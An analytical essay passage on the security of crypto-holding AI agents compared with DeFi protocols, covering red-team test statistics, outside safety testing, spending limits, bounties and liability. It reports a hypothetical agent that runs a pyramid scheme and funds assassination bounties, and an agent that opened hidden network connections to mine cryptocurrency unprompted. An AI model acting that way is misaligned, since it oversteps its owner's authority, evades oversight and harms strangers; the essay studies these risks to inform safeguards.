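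Agents also behave statistically, so an agent may respond differently to the same message on different days. A smart contract that receives the same input in the same state does the same thing every time, so a reviewer who proves that it can't pay out more than it owes has settled the question for that version.

Suppose testers attack an agent 300 times and it resists every time. The standard rule of thumb puts the highest failure rate consistent with that result at about 3/300, or 1%. If the agent receives 10,000 hostile messages a day, it could still fail 100 times. Lowering that maximum rate to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests, all on the same version, and attackers could still try something the testers hadn't thought of. However, reviewers can examine the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that enforces a spending limit, much as they examine a contract.

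A company that hosts its agent can patch it for everyone at once or switch it off, which the developers of many smart contracts can't do. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four others that act on their own. Frequent patching also makes test results less useful, because the tested version may be replaced within weeks.

The most important part of an agent, its model, usually comes from another developer. Nearly all the agents in the index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers don't raise money by selling tokens. A token-funded team that uses one of these models also gets whatever resistance to prompt injection the developer has built into it. This weakens the link between a team's funding and its agent's safety, but only for the model. The team still chooses the tools, the memory, the wallet permissions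 and who has access to the control panel, and the record suggests that security problems start with choices like these.

Relying on a few suppliers also creates a risk that most early DeFi projects didn't have. The Kelp DAO case shows how dangerous it can be for many projects to trust one company's servers. A change that made one widely used model easier to deceive could affect thousands of agents at once, however carefully each team had set up its own.

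### When the agent itself holds cryptocurrency

The DeFi record covers harm to projects and their users, but an agent with a wallet can also harm strangers. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that this combination creates kinds of harm that an agent with an ordinary bank account would not. They imagine an owner who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme that runs as a smart contract. They use the example to explain three problems:

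- **Autonomy.** No bank stands between the agent and its money, so nobody may be able to stop its payments or reverse them. The pyramid scheme could keep collecting from victims after somebody had shut the agent down.
- **Anonymity.** Blockchain addresses don't carry names. Investigators might not be able to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an agent was behind it.
- **Automaticity.** A smart contract can guarantee payment when someone meets its conditions, so strangers can work for the agent without trusting it or knowing what it is. In the darkest version of the scenario, the agent bets on politicians' deaths and then offers a bounty for killing them.

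Their real examples are much milder. In one, Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and begun mining cryptocurrency without instructions. The other two, the losses at aixbt and Lobstar Wilde, are weaker evidence than they seem, because aixbt's maintainer blamed an intruder and Lobstar Wilde gave away only its own tokens.

Thefts from DeFi projects suggest that some crypto payments are much harder to stop than others. Drift's (2026) recovery plan, published about a month after its theft, listed 130,259 ether, worth about $293 million, in four of the attackers' wallets. The ether was publicly visible, but nobody could take it back. However, the issuer of USDC had frozen about $3.4 million of the stolen funds, and the Wormhole bridge was holding up two more transfers. A council on Arbitrum also froze much of the ether that Kelp DAO's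 thief had borrowed. An agent that used only ether in its own wallet would be very hard to stop, while one that needed dollar tokens or an exchange account would be easier to stop.

Marino and Juels concede most of this. They also consider the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new culprit, and reply that agents can operate on a larger scale than people, make mistakes and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. That seems right, but the evidence so far is one unauthorised mining episode and some accidents. Their argument also doesn't depend on how the agent is funded. An OpenClaw agent with a wallet raises the same problems as one with a token, and neither kind of harm appears in the forecast for 1,000 launches.

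### How many agents have outside tests

Staufer and colleagues looked for public safety information on 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They found outside testing documented for three, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only five had published any results from internal safety tests, and only four had a safety report on the agent itself, not just on the underlying model. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety categories.

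| Measure | DeFi protocols at launch | Prominent agents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review or test | 46% of 4,108 | 10% of 30 |
| Bounty or a channel for reporting flaws | 4% | 60% |

The first row, in which agents appear far behind, is only a rough comparison. With only 30 agents, treated as a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. A DeFi audit may be just a $250 scan, and many agents may have had private tests that their developers never published.

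The second row reverses the order, partly because it counts programmes that accept reports without paying for them. Large companies often run one such programme for all their products. The index also favours large companies, and it excludes agents built for a single purpose, so it probably leaves out nearly all token-funded trading agents. Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for those.

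Even so, the agents in the index fit one of the DeFi patterns quite well, a preference for assurance that looks good. Fifteen of the 30 referred to a published safety framework, and only five had no documented compliance with security or data-protection standards, but few had results from tests of the agent. Nine reported scores on capability tests. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025) found the same imbalance in the first edition, with plenty of information on capabilities and little on safety. These developers mostly don't sell tokens, so token funding isn't needed to explain the preference.

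The index is almost a year old, and developers have released many agents since. Some have probably published more tests as well.

### Which remedies the record supports

Spending limits have the strongest support because they cut the few large losses that make up most of the total. A quarter of the thefts that Gattermayer and colleagues recorded in early 2026 cost more than $2.6 million each. If a limit had stopped every theft at that sum, total losses would have been at most about $190 million instead of $940 million, a drop of about 80% or more, even though three-quarters of the thefts would have been unaffected. This estimate assumes that each theft was as large as the largest in its quartile.

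A flat limit of $2.6 million would not work for a large lending protocol, because its customers move more than that, but an agent that shops or trades for one person rarely needs to move that much. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already uses signed mandates to limit how much an agent may spend on a user's behalf. Marino and Juels also suggest wallets that require a person's signature as well as the agent's. After Bankr and the ElizaOS tests, it seems clear that the limits have to be on by default and built into the wallet's software.

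The cases also give good support for repeating reviews after changes. Nomad introduced its flaw in an upgrade weeks after its audit, and a rewrite of Bankr dropped its block on Grok's posts. For an agent, a new model, tool, standing instruction or wallet permission should count as a change. Developers can automate many of the tests, so repeating them may be cheaper than repeating a contract audit.

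Gattermayer and colleagues also want audit reports to identify exactly which code, addresses and privileged roles the auditors examined. A draft Ethereum standard would record some of this on the blockchain. ERC-8004, a similar standard for agents, includes a registry for checks of an agent's work, and had 530,266 registered agent identities by September 2026. The danger is that people may trust a registry entry as they would a badge, without looking at what was checked. In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models. According to *Governing at Machine Speed*, the code reached users under a verified publisher badge and collected credentials from thousands of organisations.

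The case for bounties is reasonable but unproven. They suit agents because thousands of people can try different messages at little cost. But they also need new rules for deciding whether to pay for an attack that works once in 50 tries. Most agent projects couldn't afford a useful bounty alone, so the platforms that launch them would have to offer a shared one.

Rewarding the builders might also help. Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026), in *Security Incentivization*, ran an experiment with 84 software students in 14 teams. Some teams could earn bonus points for reducing the number of security issues that automatic scanners found per line of code, while the others were graded the same way without the bonus. The rewarded teams had a lower density of issues, by roughly a third if the statistical model used its usual scale. If rewards had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur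 by chance about 3% of the time. The scanners also counted some general code-quality problems, and students working for grades differ from a start-up racing to launch. Still, the experiment directly tested an idea that most of the DeFi evidence can only suggest, that people write safer code when they are rewarded for it.

Delaying the release of insiders' tokens would raise what a team stands to lose, as the calculation for the $50 million protocol showed, but there is little direct evidence that it prevents thefts. A one-year lock starting at launch would cover the months when most hacks happen, but it would have expired before the thefts from Kelp DAO, Drift and Truebit. It would also miss founders who earn trading fees from the first day, and agents whose tokens strangers created. Platforms could instead hold back part of those fees to repay users if something went wrong.

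Making teams liable for losses addresses the incentive problem most directly, but many teams can't pay. Drift put its losses at $295.4 million and had about $3.8 million in remaining assets to start a recovery fund. It issues victims one token for each dollar lost, and they can redeem the tokens for a share of the fund once it passes $5 million, when each token would be worth about 1.7 cents. Anyone who redeems early gives up the rest of the claim. Tether and other partners promised up to $147.5 million, part of it for the relaunch, and Drift planned to cover the remaining losses from future revenue. Even if all the promised money went to victims, they would still depend on Drift's trading business for nearly half of what they lost.

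Insurance doesn't yet fill that gap. Nexus Mutual has paid $18.6 million in claims in its history, according to the crypto media company Bankless, while thieves took $3.4 billion in 2025 alone. Drift's insurance fund held about $20 million, roughly 7% of the loss, and Drift left token holders to vote on whether the money should go to victims or back to the fund's depositors.

Liability could also backfire. Rass and colleagues cite earlier game-theory work in which making companies liable can, under some conditions, reduce their investment in security. Courts also can't collect from an agent whose owner nobody can identify. The most workable target for liability is probably the platform that launches agents or signs their transactions, because it has a business to protect and can set safer defaults for everyone. Bankr, for example, promised to repay 14 users. Requiring platforms to hold reserves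 in proportion to the money their agents control would make such promises more believable, though it would also favour large platforms over new ones.

### Data that could refute the predictions

The predictions are only useful if somebody can find out that they are wrong.

| Prediction | Data needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams buy visible assurance before other protection | Audits, wallet limits and repeat tests at several hundred launches | Teams set limits and repeat tests as often as they publish audits |
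| Most losses come through permissions, keys and suppliers | Loss reports that identify the route and what reviewers had covered | Most of the money goes through parts that reviewers had examined |
| Breaches cluster soon after launch | Monthly breaches, divided by the number of agents that still hold money | The rate stays level or rises with age |
| A few breaches cause half the damage | A full list of losses, including small ones | The largest tenth of breaches cause less than a quarter of the damage |
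| Practice improves after a disaster | Default settings on major platforms before and after a large theft | Defaults stay the same a year later |
| Token funding adds little risk by itself | Breaches at agents with and without tokens, matched by money and permissions | Agents with tokens suffer clearly more breaches |

Early results could also refute the forecast. If 1,000 comparable launches led to fewer than about 20 thefts in six months, or more than about 80, the DeFi rate of 4% would be a poor guide to agents, unless one shared flaw had caused most of the thefts.

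The last row of the table matters most for the argument about funding and needs the most data. Platforms such as Virtuals and Bankr could supply much of that data because they know when each agent launched, what its wallet can do and who collects the fees. They can also count the agents that have never been robbed.
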